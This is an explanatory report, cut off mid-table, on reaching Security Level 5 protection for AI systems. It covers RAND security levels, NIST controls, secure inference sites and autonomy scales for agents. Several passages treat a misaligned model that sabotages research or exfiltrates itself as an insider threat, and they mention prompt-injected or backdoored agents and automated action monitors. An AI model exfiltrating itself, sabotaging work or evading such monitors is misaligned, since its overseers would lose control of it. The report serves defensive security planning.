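# Security Level 5 Control Readiness for AI Systems: Choosing Controls for a Target Autonomy Level and Finding the Gaps

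## Security levels, security controls and autonomy levels

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five grades of protection for advanced AI models. Security at this level could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means the intelligence services of a few states. The term comes from the report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024 after interviewing some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

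Judging whether an AI system is ready for SL5 requires two more sets of terms, security controls and autonomy levels. Security controls are specified technical, physical or organisational safeguards that an assessor can check one at a time. Autonomy levels rank how much an AI system may do without human decision or approval. They matter once the system acts on its own, for example as an agent that writes code or runs experiments. Different people developed these sets of terms for different purposes, so the links between them need to be justified.

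### Model weights and why people steal them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024) concentrated on weights because they are the product of the data, algorithms and computing that make AI development expensive. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the cost of running the models of the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply to a stolen copy, so the thief can use dangerous capabilities that the developer had blocked. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already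 leaked irretrievably.

Weights are also easier to defend than most of a developer's secrets. An engineer can leak an architecture from memory, but nobody can memorise terabytes of weights. Most people who work with a model need its outputs but don't need read access to its weights, so a developer can keep the weights in a few places behind narrow interfaces.

Techniques and know-how are a harder case, and RAND now treats them separately from model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the 2024 levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and adds a parallel set of insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). In its example, a company might reasonably operate at WSL4 and ISL2. A claim of "SL5" is therefore incomplete unless the claimant specifies which asset it covers.

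### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND began by listing 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It grouped them into nine categories, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, corrupting suppliers, breaking into buildings and bribing staff. It included a vector if there was evidence of successful real-world use, if several experts testified to uses that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The categories are mostly independent routes to the weights. Excellent software security does not stop a bribed employee, and protecting one copy of the weights does not help if an attacker can take a forgotten second copy.

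RAND sorted attackers by skill, money, time and infrastructure into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each security level is defined by the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker to be stopped | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 (OC1) | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
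| SL2 (OC2) | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 (OC3) | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 (OC4) | Leading state-backed groups on ordinary operations | 100 people of varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
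| SL5 (OC5) | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion |

The rungs are unevenly spaced. Between SL4 and SL5 the attacker's headcount grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold.

RAND's experts estimated how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with ordinary defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) scores 3 for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upward. Reaching into an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside) scores 1 for amateurs, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. Getting a spy hired scores 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. As a rule, the countermeasure to a vector enters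 at the lowest security level where the matching attacker scores above 1, though RAND adjusted the results through rounds of expert comment. Some vectors matter only against states. RAND writes that there are eight, but the scores in its table show nine.

The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The SL5 benchmark, RAND's estimate of the minimum measures needed, also includes a completely isolated network for stored weights, supervision of all access, and hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source.

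RAND words its claim for SL5 more cautiously than its claims for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The experts agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on the rest. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures sufficient against any attacker to thinking that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Meeting every SL5 measure therefore gives a reasoned case for security against the strongest states, but informed people will still dispute it.

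In 2024 RAND also held that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. But according to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers can use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running already trained models, provided they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report presents a design and recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step, so it is not evidence that a working SL5 site exists.

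### How NIST builds a control

RAND offered its benchmarks to inform security teams and said they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Assessors need more detailed material, usually from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The entry for dual authorization, AC-3(2), illustrates how the catalogue is structured.

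AC stands for access control, a family of controls. One of them, AC-3 (access enforcement), requires the system to enforce the access permissions the organisation has approved. A number in brackets, as in AC-3(2), marks an enhancement, which is an optional strengthening of a control. AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve an action before the system carries it out, which makes the action harder to carry out for a lone insider or someone who has stolen one person's credentials.

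The organisation chooses which actions need dual authorization under AC-3(2) by filling in a blank in the catalogue, called a parameter. An AI developer might write "any copy of the weights out of the secure network". If it writes "deletion of audit logs" instead, it has still implemented AC-3(2), but one person could steal the model. The parameter can also be too broad. NIST cautions about dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response, and few operators would want to wait for a second approval before halting an agent that is doing damage.

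Organisations choose controls by starting from a baseline, a predefined set drawn from the catalogue. NIST publishes three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact. All three include AC-3 but none includes AC-3(2), so an organisation can implement even the high baseline in full without requiring a second approver.

An overlay, which is a published set of additions and changes that adapts a baseline to one kind of system or threat, can close that distance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft written as an overlay on SP 800-53. It requires dual authorization for critical operations on covered models (models that their developer has designated as needing SL5 protection). NIST has its own overlay project for AI. Its outline for predictive AI, released for comment (NIST, 2026), assumes that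 the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. Readers of overlays often miss this kind of prerequisite, because the document lists only additions and changes. The controls assumed to be already in place are usually far more numerous.

The organisation itself does the tailoring. It fills in parameters, removes controls that do not apply, adds others and sometimes accepts a compensating control, which is a different safeguard against the same threat. For example, a data centre that cannot staff the second approver required for dual authorization at night might propose a hardware cap on outbound traffic, set too low for anyone to move the weights out in one shift. The cap would counter an insider trying to copy the model, but not one who alters the weights in place. If the developer had chosen dual authorization to prevent tampering as well, the cap would not be an adequate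 substitute.

### Autonomy levels measure something else

At the lowest level of a typical autonomy scale, the AI system makes suggestions and a person does the work. At intermediate levels, the system acts but waits for approval at each step. At the highest level, it works unattended, and people may or may not review the results afterwards. Published scales differ in the number of levels and the boundaries between them. A system's level depends less on the model than on the permissions it is given, since the same model can answer questions for one team and run a week-long job for another. The target autonomy level is the level at which the organisation intends to run the system.

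A security level ranks attackers and an autonomy level ranks freedom of action, so either can be high while the other is low. A chemistry model that only answers questions from a few cleared scientists in one building has minimal autonomy, but it may well need SL5 if its weights would help a hostile state build weapons. An openly published model that processes a company's invoices overnight with nobody watching has high autonomy, but RAND points out that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. The invoicing agent can still pay the wrong people, which protecting its weights would not prevent.

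RAND's list of attack vectors shows the same separation. It leaves out poisoned training data and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), unless the injection leads to running code, because these attacks are less likely to be part of a weight theft. They belong near the top of the list for someone about to give an agent free use of a mailbox.

The one link between security levels and autonomy levels is insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model that sabotages research or exfiltrates itself as a distinct form of insider threat, and they name a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. An agent with a path to the weights resembles an employee with the same path, and the resemblance matters more as the agent is allowed to do more unsupervised. Their first draft contains no measures specific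 to misaligned AI, but they expect later revisions to address the threat more directly.

No published standard appears to state which SL5 controls a given autonomy level requires. RAND sorts its measures by attacker. The SL5 draft applies to models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer, and it grades staff by the sensitivity of what they can access. NIST (2025) separates single-agent from multi-agent systems among the use cases for its AI overlays, but this is a difference in architecture, and a single agent may have much more freedom than a group of agents. The SL5 draft's rules for buildings come closest to linking controls and autonomy. They draw on ICD 705, the US government's directive for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. How much of the directive applies depends on whether the developer is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, "autonomy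 threats" and stolen algorithms. That choice is based on the threat and doesn't use an autonomy scale. Anyone who derives a list of SL5 controls from a target autonomy level is therefore making their own inference and ought to show the steps.

### Control readiness

Control readiness is the extent to which the required controls are in place and shown to work, or could be within a stated time. People use "ready" here for three conditions, and an organisation can meet one without meeting the others.

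A control may be documented. For example, the security plan may list AC-3(2), with its parameter filled in and a named manager as its owner. This shows little more than that the organisation has made a decision.

Testing can show that a control works. To test dual authorization, a tester with valid credentials tries to copy the weights without a second person's approval, and the system blocks the attempt. A good tester then tries the administrator's account, the backup server and the emergency procedure, because requiring two approvals on the main route does not protect the weights if another route requires only one.

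Or a control may be off today and available on short notice. The software is installed, the approvers have passed their vetting, and a drill has established how long the switch takes. This is the condition behind the SL5 Task Force, the group that produced the draft standard. It is a non-profit, cross-industry effort, founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology and led by Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of around 40 people; by March 2026 its technical track alone had 100. Its mission is to give frontier AI laboratories the option of SL5 in the coming years, with 2028 or 2029 as the horizon, and to let them activate it within six months of choosing to. (On its page at the institute, the SL5 Task Force, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months.)

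The six months cannot include constructing a shielded building or designing AI chips with the necessary protections, which takes years and depends on what a developer asked its suppliers for long before. For that reason, Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to requirements with long lead times. A laboratory with a complete set of policies but no such building is years from SL5. The six-month figure is also a target, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

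A laboratory is protected only by the controls it is running now, even if it has built all the others and could turn them on in six months. If a state steals a model's weights in the third month, the remaining controls will be too late to protect that model.

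## What Security Level 5 can mean for an AI system in use

An assessor's first task is to define the system's boundary and name the attacker. The assessor can't take either from the label SL5, because the documents that use it cover different things. RAND (2024) covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excludes a model's integrity and availability. The SL5 draft standard covers confidentiality, integrity and availability for four kinds of asset. RAND's 2026 design for secure data centres covers confidentiality and integrity, and only for models that have finished training.

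Suppose a spy alters a model's weights so that it writes subtly flawed code. The developer may still meet SL5 as RAND defined it in 2024, because nobody has stolen anything, but it has failed the draft standard.

### The assets and the attacker

Thiergart and colleagues list four kinds of critical asset in the draft standard:

- covered models;
- research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models;
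- inputs, through which an attacker could poison a model or give it a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off);
- outputs, from which an attacker could reverse engineer a model or distil it, which means training a copy on its answers.

It is easy to overlook inputs and outputs if one thinks of SL5 only as protection for weights. A coding agent reads tickets, documentation and other people's code, and it produces patches, logs and records of its reasoning. A boundary around the servers that hold the weights would leave most of this material outside.

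Since the developer decides which models count as covered, an assessor should ask about each fine-tuned, compressed and distilled version separately. A developer could list its best research model as covered but overlook a smaller model trained on its answers, even though the smaller model may be nearly as useful to a thief.

The attacker belongs to RAND's OC5 class, which has 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add state infrastructure and access developed over decades. A state may, for example, have had someone inside a chip supplier or telephone company since before the AI developer existed. Thiergart and colleagues expect attacks through insiders, suppliers, break-ins, networks, side channels (physical traces such as power use or radio emissions) and inputs that subvert the model. The threat also includes sabotage, because a state may care more about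 denying the model to a rival than about having it.

How well a developer can protect a model from this attacker depends on how it runs the model. The table compares three arrangements.

| | Public service | Internal use on an isolated network | Secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connection | Internet | None, though encrypted links may join the developer's own sites | Limited, through one-way links |
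| Who gives it work | Anyone with an account | Vetted staff, and agents working for them | Users who can tolerate delay |
| What an agent can reach | The web and outside services | Internal systems and screened data | Whatever the operator has brought in |
| Published case for SL5 | None | A partial draft standard | A design that still needs prototypes |

### Internal use on an isolated network

The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to automating its research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to get more economic value from running its models on that research than from serving them to customers. It can therefore cut its models off from the outside world, and the draft prohibits all external network connections. NIST's control SC-7 (boundary protection) requires an organisation to put publicly accessible components in a separate subnetwork. The draft marks that part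 of the control "not applicable" because its network has no such components.

A Weight Enclave is a further isolated part of the network where systems have direct access to covered models. Training and inference (running the trained model) take place there, using only tested and signed code. A research agent's model therefore runs inside the enclave, while the experiments it writes run on confined machines in the wider network, where the rules on new code are looser.

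The isolated network may join several sites, including remote offices, as long as each meets the same physical requirements. Encrypted traffic between sites then crosses ground that the developer doesn't control. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. An assessor who doubts that this is possible should either draw the boundary around a single site or record the link as an unresolved risk.

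Isolation also prevents the agent from searching the live web, downloading software packages or calling outside services. An agent that answers customers' email or negotiates with suppliers could not do its job inside this network. Outside data first enters a physically separate staging area, where automated tools screen it for adversarial content and people review at least a sample of what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, so even an agent with no outside connection may read text that a hostile state wrote.

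### Models served over the internet

RAND assumed in 2024 that the common uses of frontier models need high availability online, usually through a programming interface. It judged that nobody could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles. In its press release, for example, RAND (2024) estimated that the most capable states would have a better than 80 percent chance of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in the software that runs the model, compared with less than 20 percent for an amateur.

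The SL5 benchmark in the 2024 study keeps weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use". That exception is the main problem for a system in use, because the copy that answers users is as valuable to a thief as the one in storage. RAND recommended developing devices that hold weights and expose only an interface suited to machine learning. They would be similar to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant boxes that use a secret key without releasing it. RAND also ranked security well above availability at SL5. Its example was a ban on connecting external devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault, which a company with paying customers would find hard to follow.

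The biggest change since then is in confidential computing, which keeps data and models encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor. Before the weights' owner releases the decryption key, the hardware must prove its identity and state with a signed report, a step called attestation. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the strategic next step, though it was not yet ready for production. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now reports up to 98 percent of normal inference performance with the protection on. This is the chip maker's own benchmark, but it weakens the objection that confidential computing slows inference too much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes confidential inference as one part of its effort to protect weights.

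Other companies want to extend the protection to weights that leave the developer's servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving servers prove they meet conditions the model's builder has approved. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is weaker evidence, since its 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the graphics processor.

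None of this brings a public service up to SL5. An attacker who physically extracts a signing key from a chip can produce a valid signature, and Help Net Security notes that the check cannot distinguish that key from an authorised one. Thiergart and colleagues observe that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host's central processor for part of their isolation. They also ask for continuous attestation, whereas NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. Confidential computing also does not stop an authorised engineer from signing malicious code after taking a bribe.

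Even perfect chips would not protect the outputs of a public service, which go to anyone with an account, including a state that collects them to distil a copy of the model. The service also accepts inputs from the same people. The draft counts both inputs and outputs as assets to protect and forbids the connection that carries them, so a public service almost by definition cannot meet SL5 as the draft describes it. RAND's narrower definition concerns only the weights, and how a public service could meet it is an unsolved engineering problem.

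The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the default path, developers are unlikely to reach SL5 before AI research becomes automated. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) gives detailed guidance for a lower level. It sets out 262 controls that RAND considers feasible within six to twelve months, but they are meant to protect against organised criminals and insiders. A developer that wants both customers and SL5 could keep its covered model on the isolated network and serve a less capable one from a separate network, but its SL5 claim would then apply only to the model that the public cannot use.

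### Secure inference data centres

RAND's August 2026 design is a third arrangement, a purpose-built site that runs a trained model and does as little else as possible. It relies on three technical measures to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that pass through the model.

Partitioning divides the site's systems into separate realms, each with a narrow job. For example, the software that reads an incoming request does not need access to the weights. If a malicious request takes over that software, the attacker still has to cross into another realm to reach the weights.

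Data diodes carry information in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, with no physical means of sending a signal back. An attacker who has broken into a realm through an incoming diode cannot send stolen data out the same way. But a useful model has to return answers, so the site also needs an outgoing path. A diode on that path stops commands from coming in through it, but doesn't restrict what goes out or how much. Restricting the output takes other controls, such as a cap on outbound bandwidth.

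Formally verified protocols govern the traffic between realms. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has the properties its designers specified, such as that a realm accepts only messages of a fixed form. This can rule out whole classes of software flaws that testers might miss. The proof covers only the specified properties. A well-formed answer could still carry hidden data, and a chip altered at the factory may not behave like the one in the proof.

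The operating limits provide much of the remaining protection. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how such limits can come about. To protect an AI data centre from a state, Comer and Young started with the losses they wanted to prevent rather than a list of threats, then aggressively cut steps and features. Their design has fixed software and no networking, tolerates delays and interruptions in service, restricts physical deliveries and keeps very few people on site. They concluded that starting with a general-purpose data centre and adding controls "has limited upside". If they are right, an assessor who finds many gaps at an ordinary site may have to recommend a different building.

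RAND's claim that proven technologies suffice for such a site is compatible with its 2024 view that nobody could yet achieve SL5. That view concerned internet-connected systems and off-the-shelf products, whereas the new design gives up most of the connectivity and much of the general-purpose equipment. The individual techniques also have a record, since operators of classified networks and power plants have used data diodes for years and engineers have formally verified small operating systems.

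The claim is weaker for the site as a whole. Parts that are proven individually can still fail where they connect, which is presumably one reason RAND asks for detailed design and prototyping. The accelerators (the specialised chips that run the model) are another source of doubt. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether chips that meet their SL5 requirements will be available in time. Isolation and guards can compensate for some of a chip's weaknesses, but not for a backdoor added during manufacture that corrupts answers without needing a connection.

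Staff and suppliers are a further difficulty because technical controls such as data diodes can't replace vetting. In a 2024 study, RAND judged that achieving every SL5 measure would probably require help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, still lists personnel and facilities alongside hardware and software among the needs a national programme would have to address.

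The design makes SL5 inference plausible for a narrow set of users. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A service like Comer and Young's is not well suited to emergency response because it may be unavailable when users need it, though planners could prepare answers in advance. An agent at such a site could work unattended for days on documents the operator had brought in, but it could not look up anything else or act on outside systems.

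### Why protecting weights does not protect insights

Algorithmic insights, the know-how that ISL1 to ISL5 cover, are among a developer's most valuable assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who stole two years of progress could match a given model with about an eighth of the computing, without copying any weights.

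Controls that suit weights often fail to protect insights, which are much smaller. A cap on outbound data can hold back terabytes of weights, but a valuable idea may fit in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at someone's screen. Insights are also spread across documents, chat messages, experimental systems and researchers' heads, so a developer cannot gather them in one guarded place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees also freely reveal a good deal in conference talks and casual conversation.

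For this reason, the insight levels rely on compartmentalisation, keeping complete insights to as few people and systems as possible. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification, insider-threat programmes and divided networks. ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated, shielded facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these higher levels to hurt productivity more than the matching weight levels, because the restrictions affect daily work.

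Insight security depends on weight security, but not the reverse. Anyone protecting insights must first reach a suitable weight level, because access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A developer that combined ISL5 with WSL2 would leave attackers an obvious way to learn those methods.

AI agents make compartmentalisation harder. In the draft standard's architecture, experiments written by a model run outside the Weight Enclave, so code and results that reveal new methods are on the wider network even if the weights never leave the enclave. An agent that serves every research team may also have access to more of the research than any employee is allowed to see. An assessor should treat the agent's working memory and logs as places where insights are stored, and check which teams' material it can combine.

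### The scope statement

Before selecting any control, the assessor should write a scope statement and have the developer agree to it. The statement names the models and their derivatives, the form of deployment, every outside connection, the assets, the kinds of harm and the attacker. It also says what the assessment leaves out. For an imaginary developer it might read:

> The system is model M, with its fine-tuned and distilled versions, working as a research agent for 80 staff on an isolated network at sites A and B. The boundary includes all copies and backups of the weights, the accelerators, the link between the sites, the staging area for outside data, and the people and suppliers with access to any of these. The assessment covers theft and alteration of the weights by an OC5 attacker (WSL5) and theft of algorithmic insights by an OC3 attacker (ISL3). It treats the model as a possible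 insider. It excludes the public service that runs model N on another network, and loss of availability. The landlord of site B is responsible for its guards and power supply, and the developer for everything else. The statement describes the system as of 1 October 2026.

The sentence about the model as an insider needs particular care because it covers threats that the draft standard does not currently address. An assessor who includes it will need controls from elsewhere.

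The division of responsibility matters whenever a developer rents space or computing. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) examines threats and security gaps in data centres that train and run models. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, NIST treats security in shared facilities as a joint duty of the operator, the tenants and the model's owner, but says most about the operator. Unless the statement names who is responsible for each part, the developer and the landlord may each assume that the other checks the backup generator's maintenance crew.

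The statement also determines which outside evidence counts. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) analyses gaps in standards for data centres that train frontier models. Its findings may help at a site that serves answers to users, but the assessor would have to show that they apply there. The assessor would have to do the same for the developer's own earlier assessments. If the developer later gives the agent a web connection, adds a third site or moves the model to a public service, the assessor has to revise the statement and check whether the controls chosen under the old version still fit.

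## Setting the target autonomy level

Once the developer and the assessor have agreed on the scope, the developer has to choose a target autonomy level and write it down. This comes before selecting controls, because an agent that waits for approval at each step needs different controls from one that runs unattended overnight. The agent may run at or below the target level, but not above it.

### Three autonomy scales

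Engineers ranked automation by level long before AI agents existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work. Carmakers, regulators and insurers now all use the six levels of driving automation in the standard SAE J3016. There is no agreed scale for AI agents, partly because the proposed scales rank different things. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some rank the agent's performance on tasks, some rank the agent's role, and others rank the user's role.

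*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) ranks systems by what a person must approve. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offered the levels to start a conversation and was unsure whether they were worth developing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role that remains for the user. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, rates each of more than sixty tasks in AI research by how much of the task AI performs.

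| Level | Reavis: what people approve | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Epoch AI: the AI's share of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system only informs, and people carry out every action | (no such level) | None |
| 1 | Each action | Operator: plans and directs, while the agent helps on request | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | A plan or batch of actions, which the system then carries out | Collaborator: shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
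| 3 | Only what falls outside set boundaries | Consultant: gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | No individual actions, but people monitor and step in | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off specified actions | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, under supervision |
| 5 | Only broad strategy, as the system sets its own goals | Observer: can watch, or shut everything off | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

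At Reavis's Level 2, a person might approve a plan to restructure a codebase, and the agent would then make dozens of changes without asking again. At Level 3, an agent might approve expenses up to $1,000 and refer larger ones to a person. Reavis thinks no business should deploy a Level 5 system today, because the controls to run one safely don't exist.

Feng and colleagues illustrate their scale with a single agent whose model, tools and task stay the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At L1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At L3 the agent leads and might ask what the user wants from the report. At L4 it chooses a format and only asks for confirmation, and at L5 it delivers a finished report without asking anything. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate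 from capability, because the same model can work at all five levels.

These differences can reverse which of two agents ranks as more autonomous. Suppose a coding agent writes a whole program from a one-line request, but a person must approve each command before it runs. It is at Level 1 on Reavis's scale and probably at 4 on Epoch AI's, because the AI does most of the work. A second agent processes figures all day with nobody watching, but can use only a calculator. It would be at or near L5 on the scale from Feng and colleagues, who give a similar example of high autonomy combined with few tools. Reavis's Level 3 fits it better, since being limited to a calculator is a narrow boundary. Epoch AI's rating might be only 1 or 2 if the arithmetic is a small part of a research task.

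Reavis's scale is the most useful of the three for setting a target, since an assessor can check approvals and boundaries against the system's settings. Epoch AI's rating barely covers permissions, and Epoch AI calls it quite subjective. It is more relevant to developers' capability thresholds for automated AI research. The user-role scale is workable, and the TrustX framework adopts it, but Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. An agent could therefore be at L2, collaborating closely with its user, with no person involved. An organisation that prefers this scale should count only people as users.

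### Granted, possible and observed autonomy

An agent's granted autonomy is what the organisation's policy allows it to do. Its possible autonomy is what its tools, credentials and settings would let it do, and its observed autonomy is what it does, as far as the logs record it. The three often differ. Reavis gives the example of a policy that restricts an agent to development systems even though the agent also has technical access to production. He calls such a policy meaningless if no mechanism enforces it.

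For SL5, possible autonomy matters most. A state attacker that takes over an agent through a poisoned document can use every permission the agent holds, regardless of policy, and so can a misaligned model. The target level describes granted autonomy, and the developer meets it only if possible autonomy is no higher.

An assessor can read much of an agent's possible autonomy from its configuration. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes how to score applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, by inspecting their code. The score goes up if the agent can execute code, runs outside a container (a sealed-off software environment), has no cap on consecutive automatic replies, has its human input setting at "never", or has no logging of its actions. Inspecting code takes little effort and avoids running a dangerous agent. It would miss an administrator's password left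 in a file that the agent can read, so the assessor also has to check what the agent can access.

Product labels are a poor substitute for this inspection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the user-role scale to 30 widely used agents, based on public documents and correspondence with developers, without testing the agents' behaviour. A single chat product could range from L1 for ordinary conversation to L5 for long research jobs. Business platforms were at L1 or L2 while helping a customer design an agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by events such as a new email. Four of the 30 agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

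### Measurements of autonomy in use

The most detailed public evidence on observed autonomy is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

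Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

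The argument has some merit, since people who approve hundreds of routine steps may stop reading them. But Anthropic sells the agent, and its evidence comes mostly from software engineering, where people can test the output and reverse most mistakes. Approval beforehand still has a clear advantage for actions that people cannot undo, such as sending a secret outside the company, because interrupting the agent a minute later is too late.

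Anthropic had Claude rate the context of each tool call. About 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones. Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower, but Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work later.

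Only 0.8 percent of the calls in the sample appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls, and a single call is enough to steal weights. An assessor should therefore use logs to check whether an agent exceeds its target autonomy level, and should not lower the agent's level just because its typical action is harmless.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how the company's staff use agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 on Epoch AI's scale, up from under 1 percent in February, and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the measurement on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

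The monitoring figures are more relevant to a target level than these percentages, which describe who did the work. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000 actions. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. An automated monitor is a control, and possibly a good one, but its approval is not a person's approval, so an agent that only a monitor checks has the same autonomy level as it would without the monitor.

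### Assigning a level

Reavis leaves open how an auditor would verify a claimed level. The working method below, which is not a published standard, assigns a level on his scale to one configuration of one system.

1. List the actions the agent can take. Start from its tools, credentials and network connections, since a job description will leave things out. An agent that can run shell commands can do anything its account can do.
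2. Mark which actions people can undo, how quickly and from what. A backup counts only if the agent cannot delete it. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret.
3. Note who approves each action: a named person, an automated check or nobody. If a person approves a script that performs 200 actions, count this as approval of a batch.
4. Record run length and reach. Run length is the longest time the agent can work without human input. Reach covers the systems, data and people it can affect, and the number of copies that can run at once.
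5. Find the most consequential action that the agent can take without a person approving that particular action. The way people control that action sets the level of the whole system. If a person must approve every action, the system is at Level 1.

Approvals on other actions don't count in Step 5. If an agent needs approval to send an email but can delete a database without it, the email approval does not lower the agent's autonomy level.

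The imaginary developer's research agent serves 80 staff on an isolated network. It writes experiments and runs them on confined machines. Suppose the developer is choosing between a permission setting that requires approval for each action and one that approves every action automatically. The agent's account permits the following actions under both settings.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Reach |
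|---|---|---|
| Edit its own copy of the code | Yes, in seconds | One project |
| Run commands on its confined machine | Yes, by rebuilding the machine | One machine |
| Read other teams' results | No | Research from every team |
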